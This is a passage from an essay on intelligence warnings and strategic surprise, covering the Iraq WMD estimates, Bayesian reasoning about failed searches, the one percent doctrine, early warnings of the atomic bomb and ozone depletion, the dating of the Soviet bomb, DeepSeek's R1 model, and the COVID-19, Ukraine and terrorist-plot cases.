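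Their view changed after March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. These could serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for 81-millimetre rockets. In 1996 Iraq had declared to inspectors rockets that used tubes of the same material and exactly the same dimensions. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which also dissented, pointed out that Iraq had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret. The CIA suggested that the rockets were a cover story.

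Everyone agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, so many analysts treated them as proof of a nuclear programme. But equipment that could be used in a weapons programme is weak evidence of one if it suits an ordinary purpose as well or better. The tubes exactly matched those of a known rocket, which made rockets the more likely use.

The agencies had other signs of a nuclear programme, including purchases of magnets and machine tools, and reports that Iraq was bringing its nuclear scientists back together. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion because of these signs and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Most other agencies relied on the tubes and gave the uranium reports little weight. The agencies' agreement looked stronger than it was because they disagreed about the evidence. Only the State Department's intelligence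 bureau found the evidence as a whole inadequate.

The claim about biological weapons depended mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities. The foreign service would not let Americans question him, but between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said. Three other sources seemed to corroborate him with one report each. In May 2002 the Defense Department issued a notice that one of them was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts kept using it. Another later withdrew his story. The CIA did not formally recall Curveball's reports as fabrications until May 2004.

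The agencies made a different mistake with chemical weapons. They estimated that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents, "much of it added in the last year", largely because satellite images showed more activity at ammunition depots. But American satellites had more than doubled their coverage of suspected weapons sites from 2001 to 2002, and the analysts did not know how much it had grown. Part of the apparent increase in activity may have been due to the additional photographs. An increase in indications is evidence of a growing threat only if the effort to find them has stayed the same, or if analysts correct for the change.

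The public version of the estimate also left out doubts that appeared in the classified one. The classified text read, "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of the weapons programmes. The CIA's public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), instead stated that "Baghdad hides large portions" of them. Readers could not tell from this that the agencies were inferring much of what was said to be hidden.

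### What searchers found

United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. It also found that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were forged. One of them dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. On March 7, 2003, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, had found no stockpiles and wanted several more months. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

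After the invasion began, Rumsfeld, by then secretary of defense again, predicted that troops would find the weapons around Tikrit and Baghdad. He told Congress the following February that he had meant "weapons sites", RFE/RL reported. The Iraq Survey Group, the coalition's team of experts, searched the country, questioned its former officials and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had apparently destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Searchers found chemical shells from before the Gulf War, but no active programme. Two captured trailers that the CIA had taken for mobile germ factories were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

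The group concluded that the tubes were for rockets, although it was odd that Iraq had insisted on very precise tubes from abroad while accepting rougher ones made at home. The investigators attributed this to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers who feared their superiors and tightened the specifications to look effective. Iraq already had 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better.

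Saddam acted as if he had something to hide. The usual explanation is that he wanted Iran and other enemies to remain unsure whether he still had the weapons. Before the war, one source told American intelligence that Iraq would never admit to having none because this would be suicidal in the Middle East. Several others said that Iraq had no such weapons. Intelligence officers tended to treat these reports as disinformation.

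### When finding nothing is evidence

In June 2002 Rumsfeld told reporters in Brussels that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. As with Grabo's fuel depots, that holds only if the searchers would have found nothing even if the thing were there. Most real searches have some chance of finding what is there but could also miss it. The odds rule used earlier for call-ups of reservists shows how strongly a failed search should count as evidence of absence.

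Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that a country has hidden weapons. Inspectors search for a month and find none. They had a 50 percent chance of finding nothing if the weapons existed, and were certain to find nothing if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5, which halves the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. If three more searches also find nothing, and are equally good and independent of each other, the probability falls to 50 percent, then 33, then 20.

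If the country hides its weapons so well that inspectors would miss them 98 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.98, and four searches that find nothing lower the probability only from 80 percent to about 79 percent. The analyst is right to learn almost nothing from these searches. Even perfect concealment, though, would only leave the probability at 80 percent. Finding no weapons can never raise it, because inspectors are certain to find none if none exist, and that result can't be any more likely if some do.

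According to the WMD Commission, American analysts took contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still concealing its weapons, which gave them "a theory that almost could not be disproved". Satellite images from 2001 conflicted with Curveball's account of the mobile facilities, and analysts attributed the conflict to Iraqi deception. The CIA's nuclear analysts later said that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. If finding weapons would have made analysts more confident, finding none should have made them at least slightly less confident. A belief in concealment can explain why a search failed, but that does not make the failure further evidence of concealment.

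Analysts could also have questioned how well Iraq could hide its weapons. Iraq had fooled them before 1991, when inspectors could not go wherever they liked. In the summer of 1991 inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence that it had been enriching uranium, and in 1995 with evidence that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its civilian industry could use. Inspectors could miss things, since they took four years to expose the biological programme, but their record does not fit a 98 percent chance of missing everything, especially for large factories. Small stocks of a biological agent would have been much easier to hide, so finding none was weaker evidence that none existed.

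### What the reviews concluded

The WMD Commission called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor collection, weak analysis and the failure to tell officials how much of the analysis rested on assumption. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell, for example, that people in the CIA doubted Curveball, whose claims he used in his speech to the Security Council on February 5, 2003. The commission reported no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) disputes this. It cites intelligence officers who told the Los Angeles Times that they were under pressure to support the government's case, and an analyst's lawsuit claiming that his CIA superiors had told him to falsify his reporting. It concedes that these claims may be wrong but objects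 that the commission did not discuss them.

In July 2004, a British committee led by Lord Butler, a retired head of the civil service, also found no deliberate distortion, but it thought the government's public dossier had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified. The committee noticed that analysts tended to overreact to earlier mistakes. They had once underestimated Iraq, so they were inclined to let worst-case estimates become the accepted view.

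Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, was equally critical of the agencies' methods but less critical of their conclusion. He considered it quite plausible that Iraq had weapons, because it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, lied to inspectors, and accepted ruinous sanctions instead of proving that it had disarmed. He thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. He also thought the official inquiries relied too much on hindsight, though he agreed that analysts had neglected negative evidence and failed to test other explanations for Saddam's behaviour.

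Jervis's view is the most convincing of these. In the example above, an analyst who began at 80 percent and gave proper weight to one good search would still have thought weapons more likely than not. It is harder to excuse the estimate's high confidence, or the officials who treated the matter as settled once inspectors were back in Iraq and could be given more time.

### The one percent doctrine

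In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney learned that Pakistani scientists had met al-Qaeda's leaders. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in 2006 that Cheney had responded that if there was even a one percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind called this rule the one percent doctrine and argued that it shaped American policy for years, including towards Iraq.

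The doctrine is a rule for decisions and does not claim that a one percent chance is a certainty. It has a sensible basis, because a nuclear explosion in a city would be so terrible that officials who waited for proof would be negligent. Wohlstetter had likewise wanted plans that did not depend on clear warning.

But the doctrine ignores the cost of the response. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a one percent chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units, that a thorough inspection costs 1 unit, and that a war costs 50. The expected loss is 10 units, so even if either response would remove the danger completely, the inspection is worth its cost and the war is not. An official who treats the disaster as certain compares 50 with 1,000 and may choose the war. He also ignores the chance that the war will fail, or will cause a different disaster that is itself more than one percent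 likely. And he cannot apply the rule consistently, because there are many one percent dangers, and responding to one may worsen another or use up the soldiers needed for it.

The doctrine also makes most evidence irrelevant. If each search had a 50 percent chance of missing weapons that were there, it would take nine clean searches to bring the probability that Iraq had them from 80 percent to below 1 percent. Until then, nothing the inspectors reported would affect the decision. It is hard to know how far this reasoning determined the choice in 2003. Pfiffner notes in *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq* that President Bush never asked a formal meeting of his cabinet or the National Security Council whether to go to war. Such a meeting might have made officials compare the consequences.

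### Iraq as an analogy for AI policy

Some discussion of AI policy draws on the politics of the war more than on the intelligence. Before September 2001, those who wanted to overthrow Saddam were one faction among several in Washington. The attacks made that faction dominant, although Iraq had no part in them. Similarly, a serious AI accident or misuse might bring to power people who fear something much larger, such as a takeover by AI systems. Their response might have little to do with the original event, and it might also be a bad one. The advice is to prepare detailed plans now for what governments should do after such a shock.

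The advice is reasonable even if the analogy is loose. An AI accident would usually reveal something about the danger of AI, whereas the attacks of 2001 revealed almost nothing about Iraq's weapons. Analysts of Iraq were looking for known weapons in a country that had owned them before, while no AI takeover has ever happened. Governments can also reverse a testing requirement or a pause in AI development more easily than an invasion, though a long pause could be expensive. Shocks do not always empower the people with the largest fears. The COVID-19 pandemic killed far more people than the attacks of 2001 but did not lead to a comparable campaign against worse pandemics.

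## The atomic bomb, the ozone layer and DeepSeek

Iraq's past misled American analysts, but they at least knew from it which weapons to look for. To foresee a danger that has never occurred, people have to start from a theory of how it would work. Physicists warned of the atomic bomb almost six years before anyone exploded one, and chemists warned that industrial gases would damage the ozone layer eleven years before anyone reported severe losses. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek surprised Washington in January 2025 because few officials were following the signs, even though they were public.

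### A weapon nobody had built

Late in 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that a neutron could split a uranium atom. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other atoms. If every fission causes two more, the number of fissions doubles with each generation. After 81 doublings, it reaches about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. A generation can last as little as a hundred-millionth of a second, so in principle the whole kilogram could split in less than a millionth of a second.

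Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build a bomb on this principle and persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was almost certain to be achieved in the immediate future. He thought it "much less certain" that bombs would follow, and suspected that they would be too heavy for aircraft, although one exploded on a boat might destroy a whole port. He had little evidence about Germany, only that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized and that an institute in Berlin was repeating American experiments.

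Einstein's letter asked only for a permanent contact between the government and the physicists, a supply of ore, and money for experiments. It did not reach Roosevelt until mid-October, after war had broken out in Europe. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which began by granting $6,000 for materials.

Einstein expected a heavy bomb because physicists were still thinking of natural uranium. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham in England, asked what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235, the rarer form that splits easily. In the autumn of 1939 Peierls had published a formula for the smallest amount that could sustain a chain reaction, but he left out the numbers because the measurements were too rough, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls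 memorandum*. Early in 1940 he and Frisch applied the formula to uranium-235 using actual numbers.

The formula rests on the fact that fission produces neutrons throughout a lump of uranium, but neutrons escape only through its surface. A bigger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so above a certain critical size it gains neutrons faster than it loses them. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, put the critical size at about a pound. They expected a bomb to explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite, destroy the centre of a big city and release lethal radioactivity that the wind would carry for miles.

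Frisch and Peierls badly underestimated the critical size. The critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is roughly 100 pounds. Because the mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, a radius less than five times too small is enough to produce an error that large. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), a physicist's reanalysis, nevertheless judges their analysis fundamentally sound. They had named the critical size as their only uncertainty and had written that a larger one would make the bomb harder to build. They had also proposed settling the matter by separating a small amount of uranium-235 and measuring it.

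Frisch and Peierls derived a short list of indicators from the physics. They suggested watching the Czechoslovak mines, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes. They doubted that looking for the plant itself would help, because it could be too small to attract attention. They believed this because they had underestimated the critical size. The American plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed tens of thousands of people. An error in a theory can therefore carry over into the signs people watch for.

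They also explained why Britain should not wait for proof that Germany had a bomb. Separating enough uranium would take months at best, so starting then would be too late. But a warning derived from published science can help someone create the danger. They wanted the memorandum kept secret because even a rumour might set a German scientist thinking along the right lines.

Germany never came close to building a bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* records Einstein's later remark that had he known this he "would have never lifted a finger". The physicists were right that a bomb could be built but overestimated Germany's effort, because they could not infer from nuclear physics what the German government had decided to fund. Their fear was reasonable in 1940, when German scientists had access to the same published data.

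### Dating the Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima everyone knew that the bomb worked, and American intelligence had to estimate when the Soviet Union would build one. In a July 1948 memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA called it "remotely possible" that the first Soviet bomb would be ready by mid-1950 and gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

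The test therefore came about ten months before the earliest date in the estimate and almost four years before the most probable one. Langan Riekhof and Lin state that it came at least five years earlier than estimated, but the memorandum they cite does not support that figure. The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress after the test that he had been wrong by only a few months, which is roughly true for the earliest date but not for the one he had called most probable.

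*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces US estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In the first, in October 1946, analysts predicted a date between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years their estimates became more precise but less accurate, as they leaned further towards 1953. On August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, they repeated the dates they had given in 1948.

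The analysts worked out how far the Soviet project had got and assumed that it would then advance at the American pace. In June 1947 they thought that it had at best a small experimental reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to test a bomb, so the earliest Soviet date was January 1950. The assumed pace was almost exactly right, although Steury considers American experience a poor guide because it made no allowance for espionage, captured German scientists or the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible. The first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later. The analysts had dated the reactor stage six months too late, and they then made their estimate later still because they believed that the Soviet Union was short of uranium.

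That belief came from prewar geological surveys, and the analysts gave it more weight than better evidence. From December 1946 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, at least 70 times total American output. Shipping documents later showed that some of it was going to a uranium plant near Moscow. Steury writes that so much calcium of such purity could have had no other use, which gives the reports a very high likelihood ratio. The analysts calculated that this much calcium implied two large plutonium reactors. But they thought Soviet ore reserves were too small for a project of that size, so they concluded that the project must be going badly. In fact the Soviet Union was mining deposits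 in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

Physics was more useful for detecting the test than geology had been for predicting it. A nuclear explosion in the air leaves radioactive particles that no natural event produces, and scientists had learned to recognise them from American tests. According to Burr (2009), the Air Force had a provisional detection network working by the spring of 1949, a year before the CIA thought a test remotely possible. On September 3 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive traces on its filters. It was the network's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the other 111. Officials did not ignore it despite the false alarms, probably because laboratories could check each alert without mobilising anything. The network detected the test only after it had happened, and not everyone heard of it. On September 20 CIA analysts still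 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

### The ozone layer

Ozone, a form of oxygen, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms plants. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, above the weather. In the early 1970s nobody had reason to connect ozone with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. The British scientist James Lovelock had found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. The amounts suggested that nearly all the CFCs ever made were still in the atmosphere, but he saw no conceivable hazard in them.

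Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would eventually go. Their answer appeared in the journal *Nature* in June 1974. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

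Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. A single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. CFCs last for decades, so the damage would continue long after production stopped.

No one had observed any loss of ozone caused by CFCs, but scientists could test most links in the causal chain separately. They measured reaction rates in laboratories, and within two years they had used balloons to detect CFCs and chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere. The size of the eventual loss was much less certain. The US National Academy of Sciences changed its estimate from about 7 percent in 1976 to more than 16 percent in 1979, and then to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984, as laboratories revised the reaction rates. Manufacturers argued that governments should not destroy a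 large industry over an unproven hypothesis. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful.

Some governments acted on the theory. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American use, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community agreed to smaller cuts. Spray cans were the easiest use to give up because cheap substitutes existed and many consumers had already stopped buying them. Refrigerators, foams and industrial solvents were exempt. World production fell for several years, then rose again as other uses grew. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

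Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported, also in *Nature*, that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay were about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. They had seen low readings for several years but did not trust them until they had brought in a new instrument.

An American satellite had been measuring ozone over the same region since 1978. Scientists who worked on the data later said that NASA's software marked any value below 180 units as suspect, because no reliable measurement had ever been so low, but kept the numbers. Their account contradicts the popular story that the software threw the low readings away. In 1984 the team noticed a cluster of marked values over Antarctica and compared them with readings of about 300 units from a ground station at the South Pole. The ground readings were wrong, but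 they gave the team reason to doubt the satellite. The British paper came out before the scientists had resolved the conflict.

Nobody had predicted a hole. The models showed a gradual loss of a few percent over the whole globe, mostly at an altitude of about 40 kilometres, but the Antarctic loss was sudden, seasonal and much lower down. Over the next few years, chemists worked out that the models lacked reactions on the surfaces of ice particles. Thin clouds form in the stratosphere during the dark polar winter, and reactions on their particles convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that attack ozone as soon as sunlight returns in spring. The chlorine came from CFCs, as Molina and Rowland had said, but it acted much faster than the models had predicted and in a different part of the stratosphere.

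Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to freeze CFC use and then halve it by the end of the century. Scientists had seen the ozone hole by then but had not yet proved its cause. Research planes were flying into it from Chile that month and found high chlorine monoxide where ozone was low, but those results came out after the signing. In 1988 a scientific panel also found ozone losses over the populated northern latitudes, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely.

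Before anyone observed a serious loss of ozone, a few countries had given up the least necessary use of the gases, but no country had a binding international obligation to cut them. The early reductions helped, since every ton not released kept chlorine out of the stratosphere for decades. But the theory alone did not persuade governments to accept costly cuts. The delay could have been more dangerous. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that if industry had chosen similar compounds of bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, there could have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

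### DeepSeek and the Hoover framework

The usual definition of strategic surprise requires a rival who acts against expectations, so it does not cover the damage to the ozone layer, which no one intended. Langan Riekhof and Lin, writing for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, propose a broader category, strategic technological surprise, for developments that "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions", alter a strategic domain and therefore require a major response. Such a surprise needs no hostile actor or intent. It can come from a scientific discovery or its timing, as with the Soviet bomb, but also from a new use of an old technology, unusually fast adoption, or side effects that appear decades later. Their examples of the last kind are asbestos and plastic, and CFCs would also fit.

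The definition requires that decision-makers be surprised and that a major response follow. Langan Riekhof and Lin admit that decision-makers therefore partly determine whether a surprise counts as strategic. This makes the category awkward to use for warning, because a danger that officials ignore would not qualify until they responded to it.

Langan Riekhof and Lin's main example is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 works through a problem in steps before it answers, and it performed nearly as well as o1, a model that the American company OpenAI had released a few months earlier. American export controls denied Chinese companies the most advanced chips, and many in Washington had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale without them. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that exploited specific features of the chips they had, an old technique that had gone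 out of fashion while chips were rapidly getting cheaper. Langan Riekhof and Lin call this a failure of imagination. They also blame a lack of regular contact between officials and researchers, because the research papers, patents and commercial activity were public.

The computer scientist Christopher Manning listed earlier signs of DeepSeek's progress in Stanford HAI's *How Disruptive Is DeepSeek?* (2025). The company had been publishing models and detailed papers for over a year. It had released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published the training cost of an earlier model in December. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called that earlier model "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" in an essay quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Amodei thought the new development was that a Chinese company had got there first. He told the interviewer Jordan Schneider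 that people who were shocked had missed many of the previous steps.

These statements all date from after the release, when it is easy to recall having expected it, and Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor. Researchers also disagreed. Russ Altman, on the same Stanford page as Manning, described the savings from better software as unexpected. Investors were surprised too, although they had every reason to read the same papers, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value. It seems safe to say that specialists were much less surprised than officials, but not that the field had predicted R1.

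The development of R1 resembles that of the Soviet bomb. Yejin Choi, another Stanford computer scientist, observed that once o1 had proved that a solution existed, it was only a matter of time before others found one. Steury makes the same point about Soviet physicists after Hiroshima. Outsiders also expected a shortage, of uranium in one case and chips in the other, to hold the second country back longer than it did. Analysts who are reassured by a shortage should look for ways around it and for signs that someone is using them.

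Condoleezza Rice and Amy Zegart, writing for Fox News, called DeepSeek a near-miss that was unlikely to give China a lasting advantage. They noted that American spy agencies look abroad and have never developed a good way to compare foreign technology with American technology, much of which now comes from companies and universities. To address this, Hoover is bringing together specialists who follow different fields, and Stanford University (2026) reports that a first group met in June. This should help when someone already knows about a development, as with DeepSeek, but it would have helped less with the ozone hole, which no specialist expected.

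### How far to trust a theory

The warnings about the bomb and the ozone layer were good because other people could check them. Physicists could repeat Frisch and Peierls's calculation with better measurements, and chemists could measure the reaction rates behind Molina and Rowland's theory in a laboratory. Critics and defenders of AI-risk arguments disagree about whether those arguments can be checked in similar ways. Even the checkable theories were poor guides to quantities, dates and the form a threat would take. The estimate of the critical mass was wrong by a factor of about 100, and estimates of ozone loss changed eightfold in five years and did not include the ozone hole.

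A warning based on a calculated mechanism can also be a false alarm. In January 1991, as war began in the Persian Gulf, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned about the smoke that would spread if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. He and his colleagues had argued since 1983 that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would absorb sunlight, heat up, rise into the stratosphere and cool the earth, and he expected the oil smoke to behave similarly. He compared the likely effect to that of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which left Europe and North America without a summer, and feared for harvests in South Asia. Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire. The Gulf became dark at noon and several degrees colder under the smoke, but research planes found that most of the smoke stayed below about 6 kilometres, where rain and wind removed it. The harvests did not fail, and Sagan later included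 the forecast in a list of his own mistakes. Sunlight does heat smoke and make it rise, but he had overestimated how high this smoke would go.

Theories about societies are even harder to test, because people respond to events. The biologist Paul Ehrlich declared in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He reasoned that the population was growing faster than the food supply. Farmers then adopted new varieties of wheat and rice, and famine killed far fewer people than he had predicted. No laboratory could have tested his claim about how farmers would respond.

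Successful warnings are easier to remember than failed ones, so a few famous cases cannot show how often theoretical warnings come true. Confident reassurances can also be wrong, even when they are based on science. Frisch and Peierls set out to correct arguments from physics against a uranium bomb, and the CIA believed on geological grounds that the Soviet Union was short of ore. Sometimes a better calculation is enough to remove a fear. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleagues could not wait for evidence, because the first time anyone observed such a fire would have been the catastrophe itself. They went ahead after calculating that the air would lose heat faster than the reaction could produce it.

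How much to spend on a theoretical warning depends partly on whether a cheap measurement can improve it. Frisch and Peierls asked for a little uranium to be separated immediately for such a measurement, and in the ozone case, balloon measurements cost little compared with replacing every refrigerator. Both measurements could be made before governments decided whether the theory was right. The case for acting before the results come in is strongest when the response would take longer than the time left once the danger is visible, as Frisch and Peierls feared.

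## What the cases show about unprecedented threats

Each of eleven cases between 1939 and 2025 was new in a different way.

| Case | What was new | Signs that existed | Who was watching | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | A weapon nobody had built | Published fission research; Germany's halt on uranium sales | Refugee physicists | Britain and the United States began work without proof of a German bomb |
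| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Six carriers in one force; torpedoes for shallow water | Many signs of war, few of an attack on Hawaii | Officers who looked mainly to Southeast Asia | Washington sent war warnings; the Army in Hawaii guarded against sabotage |
| Soviet bomb, 1949 | A second nuclear power | Shipments of very pure calcium | CIA analysts, who trusted ore surveys more | Analysts kept to their estimate of mid-1953 |
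| Israel, 1973 | A limited attack without control of the air | Record deployments; departing Soviet families | Analysts who focused on Egypt's air force | Israel called up reservists hours before the attack |
| Ozone layer, 1974–87 | Harm from gases that seemed safe | Theory and laboratory results, then low readings over Antarctica | Atmospheric scientists | A few countries banned most spray-can uses; binding cuts came after the hole appeared |
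| September 11, 2001 | Hijackers trained to fly the planes | Two reports about flight students | No office had the task | General alarm, but no warning about suicide hijackings |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Very little | Ambiguous purchases and false reports | Agencies that expected to find weapons | Invasion on a false alarm |
| COVID-19, 2019–20 | A virus that spread before symptoms appeared | Cases in China, then abroad | Health agencies with too few tests | Late and uneven measures |
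| Ukraine, 2022 | The scale of the invasion | Troop movements and field hospitals | American and British intelligence, among others | Public warnings; the heaviest sanctions came after the attack |
| Israel, 2023 | A mass ground assault from Gaza | The written plan, drills, Israeli SIM cards | Junior analysts and border observers | Commanders did not raise the alert |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | A Chinese model close to the best American ones | Published papers and an earlier preview | Specialists, but few officials | Washington reacted after the release |

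How novel a threat was does not explain whether warnings of it succeeded. The atomic bomb and ozone depletion had the least precedent, yet scientists gave early and broadly correct warnings of both because they understood the mechanisms. In 1973 Israel faced one of its most familiar dangers and had only hours to prepare. In most cases someone was looking at relevant evidence, but often they had the wrong scenario in mind or lacked the authority to act.

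### Ukraine, 2022

Russia had sent troops into Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, so analysts knew what preparations to expect before a larger invasion. The American and British warnings came three months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Copple dates the field hospitals near the border to February 19, five days before it began.

A former American intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, recalls that the CIA director flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person and that Washington declassified intelligence at a pace rarely seen before. The officer was leading a company's intelligence team at the time, and the company moved its staff out of danger in time. Governments, by contrast, had planned sanctions but imposed the most serious ones, and substantially increased weapons deliveries, only after Russian forces crossed the border. The officer blames this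 partly on the lack of a single office responsible for turning warnings into action.

Negligence explains only part of the delay. American officials argued at the time that sanctions imposed in advance would lose their power to deter. France and Germany did not believe that Putin would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of defence staff, later explained that his country's intelligence services had thought the losses from conquering Ukraine would be too heavy for Russia. They predicted the losses correctly but misjudged how Putin saw them. Although the indicators had shown what the Russian army could do, the allies disagreed about Putin's intentions.

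### COVID-19

Before COVID-19, governments had recent precedents for a pandemic in the outbreaks of SARS, MERS and Ebola. Ikani notes in a review of Erik Dahl's book *The COVID-19 intelligence failure* that pandemics ranked near the top of risk assessments worldwide. COVID-19 still caught the world unprepared, and by April 2024 countries had reported more than 7 million deaths to the World Health Organization.

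Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer who teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School, thinks general warnings of a pandemic seldom move leaders who have more immediate problems. In his Just Security article, *Lessons from COVID-19*, he is answering experts who say there was no intelligence failure, since so many people had warned of a pandemic. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, warned Congress about a pandemic, but in the same assessment he warned about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, rival powers and environmental change. Dahl asks which of these threats officials would have dealt with first.

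Specific warning was poor once the outbreak began. On January 23, 2020, a briefer told President Trump that the virus did not appear to be very deadly. A Senate committee later found that surveillance by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had missed at least half of the cases entering the United States in January and February. Until late February, the agency recommended tests mainly for people who had been to China or had met a known patient. Doctors who followed that rule could not detect infections in anyone else, so the lack of confirmed local cases was weak evidence that the virus was not spreading.

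Even a known kind of danger can differ from the version governments have planned for. Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea changed its rules so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and it was testing widely for COVID-19 by the end of February 2020. The MERS outbreak had been a warning to South Korea, although most other countries had also known about it.

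### Betts against Dahl

Betts argued after the 1973 war that intelligence failures are inevitable. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, goes further and claims that in the twentieth century every attempt at surprise succeeded. A reply, INSS's *Strategic Surprise*, points out that Gat means surprise at the start of a war, which is only one kind of strategic surprise. His claim is also hard to test, because historians may never learn of attempts that the attacker called off.

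Dahl (2011) looked for successes instead, and in *The Plots that Failed* collected 176 terrorist plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010 that were never carried out, or that killed no intended victim and caused no significant damage. Fifteen failed during the attempt, the plotters abandoned nine, and 24 failed for reasons not given in the public record. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128.

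Of those 128 plots, 89 were inside the United States. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped to stop 66 of them. Intercepted communications helped to stop eleven and the interrogation of detainees seven, with some plots counted in more than one category. The Fort Dix plot was typical. In January 2006 a group of men took a video of their weapons training to an electronics shop to have it copied, and an employee called the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group, watched it for 15 months and arrested the men after two of them tried to buy automatic rifles.

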